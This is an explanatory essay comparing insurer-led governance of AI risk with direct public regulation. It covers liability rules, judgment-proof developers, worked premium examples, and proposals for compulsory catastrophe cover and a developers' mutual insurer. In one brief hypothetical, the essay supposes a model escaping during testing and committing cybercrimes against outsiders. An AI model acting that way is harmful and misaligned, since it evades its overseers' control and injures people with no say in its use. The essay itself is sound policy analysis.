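# Insurance-Based Private Governance versus Direct Regulation of AI Risk

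## What does it mean for insurers, instead of a public agency, to police AI safety?

Under insurance-based private governance, AI companies must carry insurance against harm their systems may cause, and insurers do much of the safety policing. The insurer sets safety conditions, inspects the company, charges more for greater risk and refuses to cover applicants it considers too risky. Legal scholars call this regulation by insurance. Under direct regulation, a legislature or public agency writes binding safety duties and enforces them, usually before anyone is harmed. The two can coexist. American car makers, employers and nuclear operators already answer to both insurers and public agencies. The disagreement over AI is about which should have the larger role.

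### The policy and the law behind it

Liability insurance is a contract under which an insurer pays the damages that a company legally owes to other people, and usually its legal fees. In return, the company pays a premium, normally once a year. Underwriting is the insurer's decision whether to offer cover, at what price and on what conditions. Every policy has a policy limit, the most the insurer will pay, and most have exclusions, clauses that remove some kinds of loss from cover.

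Insurers are introducing AI policies while also excluding AI from other policies. The insurance provider Cowbell announced a standalone policy for American businesses whose AI agents act on their behalf, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). On the same day, Lucas's *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (2026) described AI exclusions spreading through general and professional liability policies. Specialist AI policies also have low limits, at most $25–50 million per customer, while the lawsuits run into billions, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute.

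Suppose an AI agent sends customers' money to the wrong accounts and a court awards the victims $80 million. If the company's insurance policy has a $50 million limit, the insurer pays that much and the company owes the other $30 million. If the company has only $10 million, the victims receive $20 million less than they were awarded. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the full damages it could owe. The threat of damages deters such a company too little, because even an $800 million award would cost it the same $10 million. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, wrote in Noema in 2024 that an AI system that killed a million people would bankrupt its maker and exhaust any plausible policy, and that beyond that point the company would have no financial reason to care how much worse the harm became.

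Insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that a company is less cautious because it bears less of the loss. A company with $100 million in the bank would pay the whole $80 million award itself if it had no policy, but only $30 million with the policy.

All of this assumes that the company owes damages. Under a negligence rule, it owes them only if the victim proves that it failed to take reasonable care. Under strict liability, it owes damages for the harm it causes however careful it was, as someone who keeps a tiger or uses dynamite does. Weil would treat frontier AI the same way. Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that when legal fault is uncertain, good lawyers can be a better investment for an insurer than good safeguards, and that a no-fault rule would lead it to focus on the technology again. But strict liability also raises product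 prices, and because many victims already have health insurance, the public pays twice for overlapping cover. Geistfeld concludes in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that strict liability could make AI safer and still leave people worse off, if the safety gain were smaller than the added insurance cost.

Where the law assigns no liability, a liability insurer has almost no reason to police safety, because it expects to pay no claims. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, made this point to a California panel whose draft had treated insurance as a useful policy tool by itself. They argue that requiring companies to buy cover does not fix the problem, because premiums would then reflect the small sums that companies expect to pay rather than the harm they cause. The gap in liability could come from holes in existing law, legal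 shields for companies that meet set conditions, federal law overriding state law, or weak enforcement.

If manufacturers of consumer products owe nothing for the harm their products cause, the victims' own health and life insurers pay. Those insurers rarely ask which products their members use, and they have no contract with the manufacturer through which to demand a safer design. Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, two law professors who made the general case for insurers as regulators in 2012, make these points in a condensed version of their article published by the Cato Institute.

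### One company under an insurer

A company that has trained its own large model and sells agents built on it to banks and retailers might apply for liability cover. It fills in a long questionnaire about its systems, past incidents and controls, and the insurer, or a specialist working for it, checks the answers. One such specialist is the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up with a safety standard for AI agents called AIUC-1. According to Fortune (2025), the standard combines the US government's voluntary AI risk framework, the EU's AI Act and a catalogue of known attacks on AI systems, and adds agent-specific requirements that an auditor can check. Companies that meet AIUC's standards can get a policy through large insurers, according to The Star's *What if AI goes rogue?* (2025).

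Next, the insurer either refuses coverage or offers it with conditions. It might require human approval for large payments, or adversarial testing before each new release. It sets a premium and a deductible, which is the first part of any loss that the company must pay itself. Better safeguards may earn a discount. In Ben-Shahar and Logue's example, car insurers often take 20 percent off for an anti-theft transmitter. During the year, the insurer may monitor and advise the company, much as pollution insurers send engineers to see how a landfill operator disposes of waste.

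The policy expires after twelve months, and the insurer and customer then negotiate again with another year of evidence. Premiums can rise sharply at renewal. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes how cyber insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums after an unexpected wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020.

When an AI agent causes a loss and the insured company makes a claim, the insurer investigates, usually runs the legal defence, and either pays up to the policy limit or refuses to pay. Insurers often accept an applicant's answers on trust and examine them closely only after a claim. If they find a material falsehood that they relied on, they can cancel the policy and pay nothing. Ben-Shahar and Logue defend this practice as a low-cost way to keep applicants honest, since the insurer has to investigate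 only the few who claim. But when an insurer cancels a policy, victims may be left with only what the company itself can pay.

In *Regulation by Liability Insurance*, law professors Tom Baker and Rick Swedloff sort insurers' tools into seven groups: risk-based pricing, underwriting, contract wording, claims handling, help with preventing losses, research and teaching, and dealings with public regulators. The last two affect more than the individual customer. For example, American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new models, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags.

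An insurer can refuse to cover a company, but it cannot send anyone to prison or close a laboratory. Its power therefore depends on how much the company needs insurance. In *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, Trout, Dattani and Kvist describe this need as commercial, because smaller AI vendors must have insurance to win contracts with large businesses, and must adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it. Withholding insurance can have drastic effects. In 2012, according to CSIS, the United States and its allies kept most of the world's tankers from carrying Iranian oil by cutting off their liability insurance, which nearly all major oil terminals required before letting them dock. But a company rich enough to cover its own losses can do without an outside insurer. Google and Microsoft already insure themselves through captive insurers, which are subsidiaries that insure their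 parent company.

For AI, much of this sequence is still only proposed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists eight components that a working market would need, from incident data to claims management, and treats them as still to be built. A few insurers already run parts of the process. CSIS reports that Munich Re itself evaluated an AI mortgage-screening tool that it insures, and that underwriters at Beazley ask structured questions about AI governance before they offer cover.

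### The same company under a public agency

Under direct regulation, a statute places a duty on the company whether or not its customers care about safety. California offers two examples. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have made developers of the largest models submit plans for testing and reducing the risk of "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. It would also have imposed a duty of reasonable care and let the state's attorney general sue for damages after a breach (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). SB 53, which became law in 2025, requires large AI companies to report their risks and safeguards. It caps the penalty at $1 million, even for incidents that kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

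Under direct regulation, a company files reports with the agency, or admits an inspector where the statute provides for one. If it breaks the rules, it pays a fine, which usually goes to the state rather than the victims. A stricter regime can prohibit the activity altogether. Drug companies must show that a medicine is safe and effective before they may sell it, and they can't avoid this requirement by paying a higher insurance premium. In AI, the Trump administration used export controls in 2026 to restrict two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

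Ben-Shahar and Logue describe agency regulation as a mandate and insurance as a menu. An agency typically sets one level of safety for everyone. An insurer puts a price on each precaution and lets the company choose, so companies that can reduce risk cheaply do more of it. This flexibility is attractive when a bad choice causes minor damage, such as a dented car, but harder to accept when one company's choice could cause a catastrophe. In those cases, an insurer would probably have to act more like an agency, setting fixed conditions and refusing some coverage outright.

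### The regulation thesis

Insurers do many of the things that regulators do, but this may not reduce harm. The claim that it does is usually called the "regulation thesis", a name coined by Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, law professors who doubt it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, states the thesis in a testable form: despite moral hazard, companies that buy insurance cause less harm than they would if only liability, market pressure and self-interest restrained them.

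Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, base their case for regulation by insurers on information and incentives. An agency often inspects only a small sample of what it regulates, and a court hears only what the parties bring to it. An insurer has to collect data on its customers to set premiums. Once it has sold a policy, it keeps the money it would have paid out for any loss it prevents. It can also take customers from rivals by requiring a precaution that costs less than the losses it averts and cutting the premium by more than that cost. Unlike an agency, an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk. Ben-Shahar and Logue conclude that government could outsource some regulation to insurers if they have better information and incentives. They do not say that insurers always have both, and they concede that an insurer's interests can diverge from society's.

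Abraham and Schwarcz replied in 2022 that this literature measures insurers against the wrong baseline. In their view, deductibles, audits and risk-based premiums mostly undo carelessness that the insurance itself caused, and proponents have mistaken this damage control for regulation. Suppose a company would cause $10 million of harm in an average year without insurance, $14 million with insurance but no inspections, and $11 million with both. The insurer can truthfully report that its inspections prevented $3 million of harm, but the public is still $1 million worse off than if the company had never bought insurance. *The Dark Side of Insurance* argues, more harshly, that although each insurer gains in the short term when its own customers become safer, insurers as a group have a long-term interest in risk persisting because their business depends on it.

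The two camps disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Trout regards it as undisputed that insurance sometimes reduces harm on balance, and sees the disagreement as being about how often, how strongly and under what conditions it does. Dedicated AI insurance is too new to have settled any of these questions.

### Three positions on AI, and five tests

Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani would make insurers the main enforcers of AI safety. Trout writes that regulating frontier AI "can be largely outsourced to the market". Their latest proposal, *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), gives the job to a mutual insurer owned by the AI companies it insures. Kvist and Dattani co-founded AIUC and Trout works there, so they have a commercial stake in the answer, although Trout finished his research before joining and without the company's money. A bigger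 limitation is that Trout's long article compares insurance chiefly with liability alone and expressly leaves aside any detailed comparison with licensing or direct supervision, so it cannot show that insurers would do better than a public agency.

CSIS treats insurance as a supplement to public measures. It expects a great deal of insurers, but only after government has built an incident database, licensed independent verifiers and prepared a backstop, a public promise to pay losses that private insurers cannot bear. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung similarly see liability law as filling gaps until administrative regulation arrives, a view that Weil (2024) describes and rejects in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*. If the three are right, insurers who enforce that liability could hardly play more than a supporting role.

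For chatbots and AI agents, Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff expect insurers to pool losses and shield customers from lawsuits but do little to improve safeguards. They make an exception for harms that are visible and frequent enough to count, such as self-driving car crashes. They propose compulsory reporting to public authorities as a remedy. Trout also supports reporting duties, and CSIS wants the incident database before anything else. All three would have government collect or compel information that the market has not produced, but they disagree about who should act on it.

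Five tests help to decide between insurers and a public agency. *Speed* is how quickly an overseer can change its requirements when the technology changes. CSIS credits cyber insurers with keeping pace while Congress debated for decades, but it also estimates that their market took about 20 years to mature. *Expertise* is whether the overseer can tell a safe system from a dangerous one. Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that most insurers have the necessary technical staff, and Ball and Ramakrishnan have similar doubts about government.

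*Capture* occurs when an overseer's decisions shift towards the interests of those it oversees. Insurers risk it because they earn their revenue from the companies they inspect, and agencies risk it because those companies lobby them. *Coverage gaps* are the harms and companies that escape oversight. Exclusions and policy limits create gaps in insurance, but statutes have gaps too. SB 1047 would have applied only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that this would almost certainly have excluded o1-mini, a small OpenAI model that outperformed many larger ones at coding and mathematics.

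*Legitimacy* concerns who has the right to decide how much danger the public must live with. Insurers don't answer to voters, and nothing obliges them to weigh public interests beyond their own losses. CSIS accepts that this objection is fair but replies on practical grounds that comprehensive federal statutes have often been politically impossible to pass, or obsolete by the time they passed.

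## How can insurance make a company more careful, and when does it make it less careful?

Insurance can make a company more careful by replacing a remote chance of ruin with a yearly premium that falls when the company becomes safer. It can also make the company less careful, because the insurer will pay for the accident. Which effect is stronger depends on how careful the company would have been without insurance, which in turn depends on how well the threat of lawsuits deters carelessness.

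### Lawsuits or safety rules

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, proposed four factors for choosing between liability and safety regulation in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). One is whether companies or the authorities know more about a risk. If companies understand it better, liability has an advantage because it lets them choose the precautions. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that AI developers know the abilities and weak points of their systems far better than a regulator could.

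Two other factors can favour regulation. A company may be unable to pay for all the harm it does, and its victims may never sue, perhaps because they can't trace the harm to its source or because each lost too little to bother. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, gives election interference by AI as an example of harm that would probably produce no legal claim. The remaining factor is administrative cost. Courts cost money only when somebody sues, while the public pays for an inspectorate every year, even when there are no accidents.

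Insurance mainly affects the ability to pay. It does nothing about harms for which nobody sues.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, put these ideas into a formula. A company chooses its spending on care, x, to make this sum as small as possible:

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Here p(x) is the chance of an accident, which falls as the company spends more on safety (x), and q is the chance that someone sues. The last term is the harm h or the company's assets y, whichever is smaller. Society's cost is x + p(x) × h. If victims might not sue, or if the harm exceeds the company's assets, the company spends too little on safety.

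The regulator in this model doesn't know how much harm each company could do, so it sets one standard to suit the average. That standard requires too much care from the safer companies and too little from the more dangerous ones. Shavell found that using both regulation and liability is usually best. The regulator can then set a lower standard than it would alone, because liability leads the most dangerous companies to take more care than the standard requires. But when companies' assets or the chance of a lawsuit are low enough, liability adds nothing to what regulation achieves. Regulation can also help when the authorities know of a danger that companies underestimate.

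### A worked example

Suppose a safety measure costs an AI company $100 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. On average, the measure saves society half a percent of $50 billion, or $250 million a year, so it is well worth its cost. But the company has only $5 billion in assets and can't lose more than that. The measure saves the company only half a percent of $5 billion, or $25 million a year, so the company skips it.

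Now suppose the law makes the company carry $2 billion of cover, and the insurer knows the odds exactly and charges only enough to cover the claims it expects to pay. The premium is $20 million a year without the measure and $10 million with it. The company would still lose its own $5 billion in a disaster, because the policy pays for little of the damage. The measure therefore saves the company $10 million in premiums and $25 million in expected losses, a total of $35 million, which is still much less than $100 million.

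Price alone is enough only if the company's assets and cover total at least $20 billion, because half a percent of $20 billion is $100 million. The company has $5 billion in assets, so it needs at least $15 billion of cover.

| Arrangement | What the measure saves the company each year | Does the company take it? |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $25 million | No |
| $2 billion of cover, priced on risk | $35 million | No |
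| $15 billion of cover, priced on risk | $100 million | Breaks even |
| $50 billion of cover, priced on risk | $250 million | Yes |
| $50 billion of cover, priced on revenue | Nothing | No |

In the last row, insurance has made the company less careful. Its $5 billion is now protected, and its premium stays the same whatever it does about safety. Without insurance, it had a financial incentive of at least $25 million to take the measure.

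Shavell (1986) proved in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that if the law requires full cover, a company takes the right amount of care when insurers can observe how careful it is, and no care when they can't. He expected insurers to be better at assessing equipment than behaviour. For example, they can check that a nuclear plant has a safety device more easily than they can judge how well it trains its operators. Similarly, an AI insurer could confirm that a shutdown control exists, but it would struggle to find out whether managers took an alarming test result seriously.

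The company in the example would not buy the $2 billion policy voluntarily, because it would pay $20 million a year for a payout that would go entirely to victims, and a disaster would still bankrupt it. Shavell gives the case of a person with $30,000 who buys $100,000 of cover and spends seven-tenths of the premium on losses he would never have had to pay. In his model, a company that cares only about its average result buys no cover against harm greater than its assets. This is the economic argument for making insurance compulsory. But the same model shows that compulsory insurance does harm if insurers can't observe the risks they are pricing.

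The table assumes strict liability. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so the measure would save the company its whole expected loss of $50 million instead of half of it. An uninsured company would then need $10 billion in assets to find the measure worthwhile, compared with $20 billion under strict liability. This is true only if courts treat the measure as part of reasonable care. Weil argues that courts usually ask only whether a developer adopted well-established precautions, so a new one might not count.

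### Making the measure a condition of cover

The insurer could instead refuse to cover the company unless it takes the measure. If the company may not operate without insurance, it then has to spend the $100 million, even though the policy is only $2 billion. Society gains $150 million a year after that cost. Price alone would lead the company to take the measure only if the policy were very large.

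However, the insurer has little reason to insist on the measure. With $2 billion at stake, the measure saves the insurer $10 million a year in expected claims. The condition leaves the company $65 million a year worse off, because the measure costs it $100 million and saves it $35 million. A competing insurer could drop the condition and charge $30 million for a policy on which it expects to pay $20 million in claims. The company would still save $55 million by switching.

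Even without a competitor, the insurer could earn more by charging extra to waive the condition than by enforcing it. The insurer and the company together have $7 billion at stake in a $50 billion disaster, so the measure saves the two of them only $35 million.

The insurer may still insist on precautions if it fears the loss more than its average cost would justify. Trout argues that insurers work harder to prevent claims large enough to threaten their survival, and that solvency rules strengthen this motive. European insurers must hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5 percent confidence, so they have to plan for a disaster with a 1 percent yearly chance. But this applies only if the policy is large compared with the insurer's capital.

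### Requiring the measure by law

A public rule requiring the measure produces the same $150 million gain without depending on the company's assets, its insurance or an insurer's willingness to insist on the measure. The rule works as long as the agency chooses the right measure and enforces it. If the agency requires a useless measure at the same price, the company spends $100 million a year without making anyone safer.

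With these numbers, the agency can be wrong more often than right and still do good on average. It needs to choose an effective measure just over 40 percent of the time, because 40 percent of the $250 million saved equals the $100 million spent. It has less room for error when the danger is smaller. If a company's worst disaster would cost $10 billion, even the effective measure saves only $50 million a year, which is $50 million less than it costs. A uniform rule would still require that company to adopt it.

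A safety rule also does not settle whether the company should be doing the work at all. After taking the measure, the company still causes an expected $250 million of harm a year but expects to pay for only $25 million of it. Suppose the product is worth $200 million a year. The company goes ahead because it counts only $125 million in costs, when the true cost is $350 million. Shavell regards this as a basic weakness of safety regulation. If the company had full insurance at an accurate price, it would pay for the remaining harm through its premium and would give up the product. But full insurance would require $50 billion of cover, far more than any insurer sells.

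### Are trillion-dollar developers judgment-proof?

A company with $5 billion in assets is more like an AI start-up than like Google. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) gives judgment-proofness, a company's inability to pay the damages it owes, as the first reason for compulsory insurance. A year later, Trout checked this idea against developers' finances and changed his mind.

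Trout asked which developers a $20 billion judgment would bankrupt. He chose that figure because it was roughly the most that commercial insurers could pay. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would survive, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions, but several start-ups probably would not. He was unsure about OpenAI, then valued at $300 billion, and Anthropic, at about $60 billion, because either might be able to raise more money from investors.

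Those figures are from 2025. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day on the stock market, according to the Associated Press in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Its base share offering came to about $81 billion. If most of that went to the company, it could pay a $20 billion judgment and keep operating. OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). A company losing that much may need money from investors to pay a large claim.

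A company's market value, the total price of its shares, is a poor guide to what victims would receive, because it rests largely on profits the company has not yet earned. A disaster that led to a $50 billion claim would also frighten customers and investors, making it harder for the company to raise the money by selling shares or borrowing. Selling its assets might not raise much either. Trout notes that AI start-ups own mainly algorithms, know-how and a brand, which are hard to sell in a bankruptcy, and that their staff can leave for competitors because California does not enforce non-compete clauses.

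But a company's market value matters more for deterrence, because shareholders lose it in a bankruptcy even if none of it goes to victims. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which owners also fear losing future profits. In that model, a company may take more care than is efficient when lawsuits are the main threat to its survival. When weak profits are the main threat, it takes less care than its limited assets alone would predict. A start-up spending heavily to keep up with competitors is closer to the second case.

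In the worked example, a developer that could pay the full $50 billion would save $250 million a year by taking the measure, so it would take it even without insurance. A $2 billion policy would barely change that incentive. So for losses in the tens of billions, the richest developers don't look judgment-proof, and premiums would add little to what they already stand to lose.

The very worst disasters could still cause damages greater than an AI company's value. At $2 million a death, the million deaths in Weil's example would come to $2 trillion, more than Anthropic's market value that day. Trout's test could not detect this problem because he based the damages on what insurers can pay, not on the harm AI might cause. Insurance would hardly help, since $20 billion of coverage would pay for only 1 percent of the damages.

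Weil proposes to address these dangers through punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. If an AI system did modest harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, its developer would also pay for the risk of the catastrophe. This works only if near misses are common. Weil calculates that if there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, courts could deter harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable loss. If there were only ten, courts could deter harms up to just ten times that loss, and he says that an approval system like the one for medicines might then be necessary.

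### Other reasons a developer may be careless

If rich developers already have enough to lose, the case for insuring them has to rest on something other than money. Trout looks for a net regulatory effect, which is the harm that insurance prevents minus the harm that moral hazard adds. He starts with what already makes the company careless, because an insurer cannot improve on a company that takes the right amount of care. He then asks how much of that carelessness an insurer would correct.

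Competition is one reason AI developers may neglect safety. They are racing for a market they expect to be enormous. This encourages some safety work, since customers notice when a chatbot invents facts and the company that fixes this wins business. But a precaution against a rare catastrophe wins few customers. Trout cites reports that leading companies rushed their tests for dangerous abilities, and a survey in which about 70 percent of machine-learning experts wanted safety research to get more priority. This evidence suggests neglect, though it doesn't show how much care would be enough.

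An accurate premium would not slow the race. Trout concedes that companies would face the same trade-off as before, so the insurer would have to impose a minimum standard on all of them. He thinks it could do so because it doesn't mind which of its customers wins. The problem of the $10 million stake arises again here, and he answers that one insurer should cover all the leading developers for very large sums.

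A company that pays for safety research bears the whole cost, but its rivals can copy the results. Weil accepts that liability can't fix this and suggests prizes and public subsidies. Trout thinks a single insurer could also fund such research, because it would benefit from every claim prevented at any developer. But he doesn't expect it to fund entirely new ways of building AI that have no bearing on its customers' existing products, so those would still need public money.

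Developers also share a reputation. A serious accident at one could turn the public and legislators against them all, as happened to American nuclear operators after Three Mile Island in 1979. The careless company bears only part of that damage, so it has too little reason to prevent it.

Overconfidence may matter even more in a young industry. The fastest developer is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger, a version of what economists call the winner's curse. Trout argues that a premium corrects this because an optimistic founder has to pay a certain cost now instead of an uncertain one later. But optimistic founders are also the least likely to buy insurance, so he would require them to buy it. Insurers may also misjudge the risk, since nobody has records of past AI catastrophes.

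A developer may expect the government to rescue it if the economy or the military depends on its systems. Insurance can replace that expectation only for losses up to the policy limit. Trout adds that a disaster might bring a public backlash instead, and a company that expects a backlash has less reason to count on a rescue.

Most of these problems are worst when the victims are outsiders rather than customers. A developer has a commercial reason to keep its coding agent from crashing customers' systems, because those customers can go elsewhere. That reason is weaker when a model escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes, because the victims may never have bought anything from the developer. Trout therefore sees the most room for improvement in catastrophes that harm outsiders, though he did not try to measure how large the improvement would be.

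### What decides how much an insurer improves

Trout says that how much of this carelessness an insurer would correct depends on the policyholder, the risk, the insurer and the insurance market.

Insurers can supervise a few large companies with good records more easily than thousands of small ones, and a large policy can justify the cost of inspecting the company that holds it. People in the insurance industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get much more attention than smaller ones. Monitoring can make people more careful. In an American study Trout cites, drivers who accepted monitoring in return for a possible discount were safer than others to begin with, and then became 30 percent safer.

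The type of risk also matters. When legal fault is uncertain, an insurer may spend on lawyers instead of safeguards. Late claims also make insurance less effective at encouraging care. Workers who breathed asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s sued decades later, too late for a higher premium to change what their employers had done. With new risks, insurers often prefer to sell small policies and learn the odds from the claims. They can't do this with a catastrophe, so they usually stay out of the market unless government pushes them to enter.

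Trout expects the most from mutual insurers, because their policyholders own them and gain from every loss they prevent. Specialist insurers with their own engineers come next. He expects little from captives, which share their parent company's outlook. The worst arrangement is a compensation fund with a flat levy, such as the American oil-spill fund, which draws most of its income from a fixed tax on each barrel. An oil company pays the same tax per barrel however careful it is, so the fund has the same defect as the policy priced on revenue in the worked example.

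Competition among insurers also weakens prevention. An insurer that pays to make a customer safer may lose that customer to a rival that didn't pay for the improvement and can charge less. A monopoly insurer keeps the benefit, and some studies have found that monopoly insurers invest more in preventing losses.

But a single insurer can also discourage safety improvements. Under a negligence rule, courts often judge a company by the normal practice of its industry. If one developer adopts a better precaution, the others may start to look negligent, and the insurer they share has to pay their claims, so it might prefer that nobody raise the standard. To address this, Trout proposes strict liability, under which the insurer pays for the harm regardless of what the rest of the industry does.

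## What do the proposals to put insurers in charge ask for?

The proposals for insurer-led AI safety differ on who must buy cover, for which harms, up to what limit and from whom, and on how much work they leave to the state. Trout argues that one kind of insurance mandate would change almost nothing, while another would lead to a single insurer working to prevent catastrophes at all the leading developers.

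### The nuclear model

The law scholar Anat Lior brought insurance into the debate over AI regulation with the article *Insuring AI* (2021). Trout cites it for the point that insurance can help small companies, which struggle to spread their own risks, innovate and compete with larger ones. Lior had argued in 2019 that the law should treat autonomous AI somewhat like an employee, whose employer is liable for the harm the employee does even if the employer was not careless.

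In 2024, Trout drew up a full insurance scheme modeled on the one for American nuclear power. Frontier developers would have to insure against "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. A law might define these events by the cost of the damage, the kind of technical failure, the threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid).

Developers would be strictly liable for these events. Their liability would also be exclusive, meaning that victims could claim only from the developer, even if a bank or hospital was running the model when it failed. Insurers would then need to set money aside for one company per disaster instead of several, so they could offer that company more cover. The law would also cap damages to keep premiums affordable. Trout suggested that a cap much above $200 billion would lead developers to scale back their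 work without making them more careful.

He wanted the cap to be well above what a developer could pay, since a lower one would weaken the threat of damages. That condition was easier to meet in 2024. Anthropic is now worth far more than $200 billion, so a cap of that amount might protect its shareholders from losses they would otherwise fear.

Trout named no policy limit. He expected insurers to pool their money, because none would take on such a risk alone, and he thought pooling would remove the competition that discourages them from investing in prevention. If the pool overcharged, government could regulate its premiums or encourage developers to form a mutual insurer. Government might also reinsure losses too large for any private insurer. Trout thought insurers might regulate these risks better than public institutions could at the time, but he did not present insurers as a full substitute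 for those institutions.

### A weak mandate and a strong one

In December 2025, Trout compared two ways of making insurance compulsory. He calls the weaker one broad, shallow and permissive. Many developers and many companies that use their models would have to insure against a wide range of harms, including small and frequent ones. Policy limits would be around $100 million. Insurers could exclude catastrophes, and a company could satisfy the law with a policy from an insurer it owns (a captive).

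Trout expects insurers to sell this cover readily, with several specialists in unusual risks competing for customers. Uncertainty would push their premiums up, but they would also cut prices to win business and collect claims data before their rivals. Most would do little analysis in advance. If the law accepted financially weak insurers, prices could fall even further below what the true risk would justify.

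This mandate would at least let businesses know whether they had cover for AI, because insurers would probably remove it from their existing policies and sell it back as an add-on. But it would do little to make frontier AI safer. Google and Microsoft would use their own captive insurers, and other insurers would exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them. Even a ban on that exclusion would not help much when policies are small. An industry insider told Trout that an insurer might at best form a working group on catastrophic AI risk, and at worst add the task to "someone's already crowded desk".

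Trout prefers a mandate that is narrow, deep and restrictive. Only the few developers at the frontier would have to buy cover, and only for catastrophes that the law names. His examples are failures of critical infrastructure, harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and systemic harm from widespread use of AI agents. The policy limit would be about $2 billion or more. Insurers could not exclude the named catastrophes, and cover from captives (insurers owned by the companies they insure) would not count. The insurer would also need a high financial rating, such as an A from AM Best, because the need to protect that rating gives it a reason to resist developers who want lower premiums.

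The price would be high. After talking to insurers, Trout estimated that a few might sell cover of up to a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6–10 percent of the limit. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05–0.5 percent of the limit. An insurer charging 10 percent would break even on claims if it paid out the full limit once every ten years, so the price probably reflects uncertainty more than any estimate of the risk. At the same rates, a $2 billion policy would cost a developer $120–200 million a year, which is at most half a percent of OpenAI's revenue at its recent rate of $10 billion a quarter.

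However, Trout doubts that anyone would sell a policy that large. Much above $500 million, he expects the ordinary market to fail.

### Why the strong mandate would create a new insurer

Trout treats this market failure as an opportunity. Developers would need a policy that nobody sold, and they could not insure themselves through captives. Government could then encourage them to form a mutual. If they failed to agree on one, government could threaten to create a joint underwriting association, a pool in which several insurers jointly cover a risk that the ordinary market will not. Insurance regulators have to approve such a pool, and government can force insurers to take part. American nuclear power uses both a mutual and an insurers' pool.

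Trout does not want the mandate to halt AI development just because nobody offers the insurance. The new insurer would therefore have to be ready before developers were required to buy coverage, or the law would have to give developers time to set the insurer up.

Trout prefers the mutual partly because it would be cheaper, since it would have no outside shareholders and would return any surplus to its members. It could also borrow engineers from the developers, who employ most of the people with the relevant knowledge. An insurers' pool would charge more, have a more hostile relationship with developers and probably spend less on prevention. Trout still considers the pool a good second choice because, like the mutual, it would almost certainly have a monopoly, and its staff would work only on AI catastrophes.

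A mutual with few members would not spread the risk widely. If it had five equal members and no reinsurance, a $2 billion claim would cost each of them $400 million. To earn the required rating, the mutual would also need much of that money, or firm promises of it, before any disaster happened.

The bigger concern is that a monopoly insurer might not demand enough safety. In the earlier worked example, with a $2 billion policy, the $100 million safety measure saves the company and its insurer only $35 million a year combined. A monopoly insurer could require the measure without losing the customer to a rival, but it would have little financial reason to.

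A mutual has another reason, because its owners also lose if an accident at one developer turns the public against all of them. If a disaster would cost the other members more than $13 billion in lost business, halving its 1 percent yearly chance saves them over $65 million a year on average, enough to make up the difference. Losses that large are plausible, since developers are now worth hundreds of billions of dollars or more. A joint underwriting association would not count these losses, because its owners are insurers. This is a stronger argument for the mutual than its lower premiums, but it applies only to accidents that the public would blame on the whole industry.

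### The AI mutual of 2026

In January 2026, Trout proposed a mutual first and a mandate second. Developers would insure one another against catastrophes and pay premiums based on their riskiness and level of activity. Government would only need to show its support, mainly by signalling that it would not challenge the arrangement. The US McCarran-Ferguson Act already shields insurers from much of federal antitrust law, but it does not protect boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily exclude an AI company. It would presumably need published standards to justify refusing a reckless developer.

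If developers did not form a mutual, government could require catastrophe cover and more or less force insurers to provide it jointly. Without that threat, the most overconfident developers could stay out of the mutual.

Trout, Kvist and Dattani developed the proposal in September 2026. Their mutual would enforce safety standards, have its members' experts review incidents, and pool money for safety research. They argue that liability law alone is a poor way to learn from accidents, because courts are slow and lack expertise, and lawyers settle most cases without an expert investigation of what went wrong. Incident reviews would provide that investigation, and the members' shared money would give them a reason to act on the results.

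Members would split the cost of the pooled research, so no developer would have to pay alone for work that the others could copy. Developers outside the mutual could still benefit for free.

### AIUC's case for linking standards, audits and insurance

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company begins with insurance that companies buy because their customers want it. In their earlier opinion article, Trout and colleagues predict that government rules for AI will be either too broad or soon out of date, and they argue that insurers can adapt faster.

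Their main example is copyright. In late 2023, Microsoft promised to protect customers against copyright claims over its Copilot tools. Within months, other companies, including OpenAI and Adobe, had made similar promises because customers had come to expect them. Smaller vendors could not make such a promise credible on their own, so some bought insurance and accepted the insurer's conditions.

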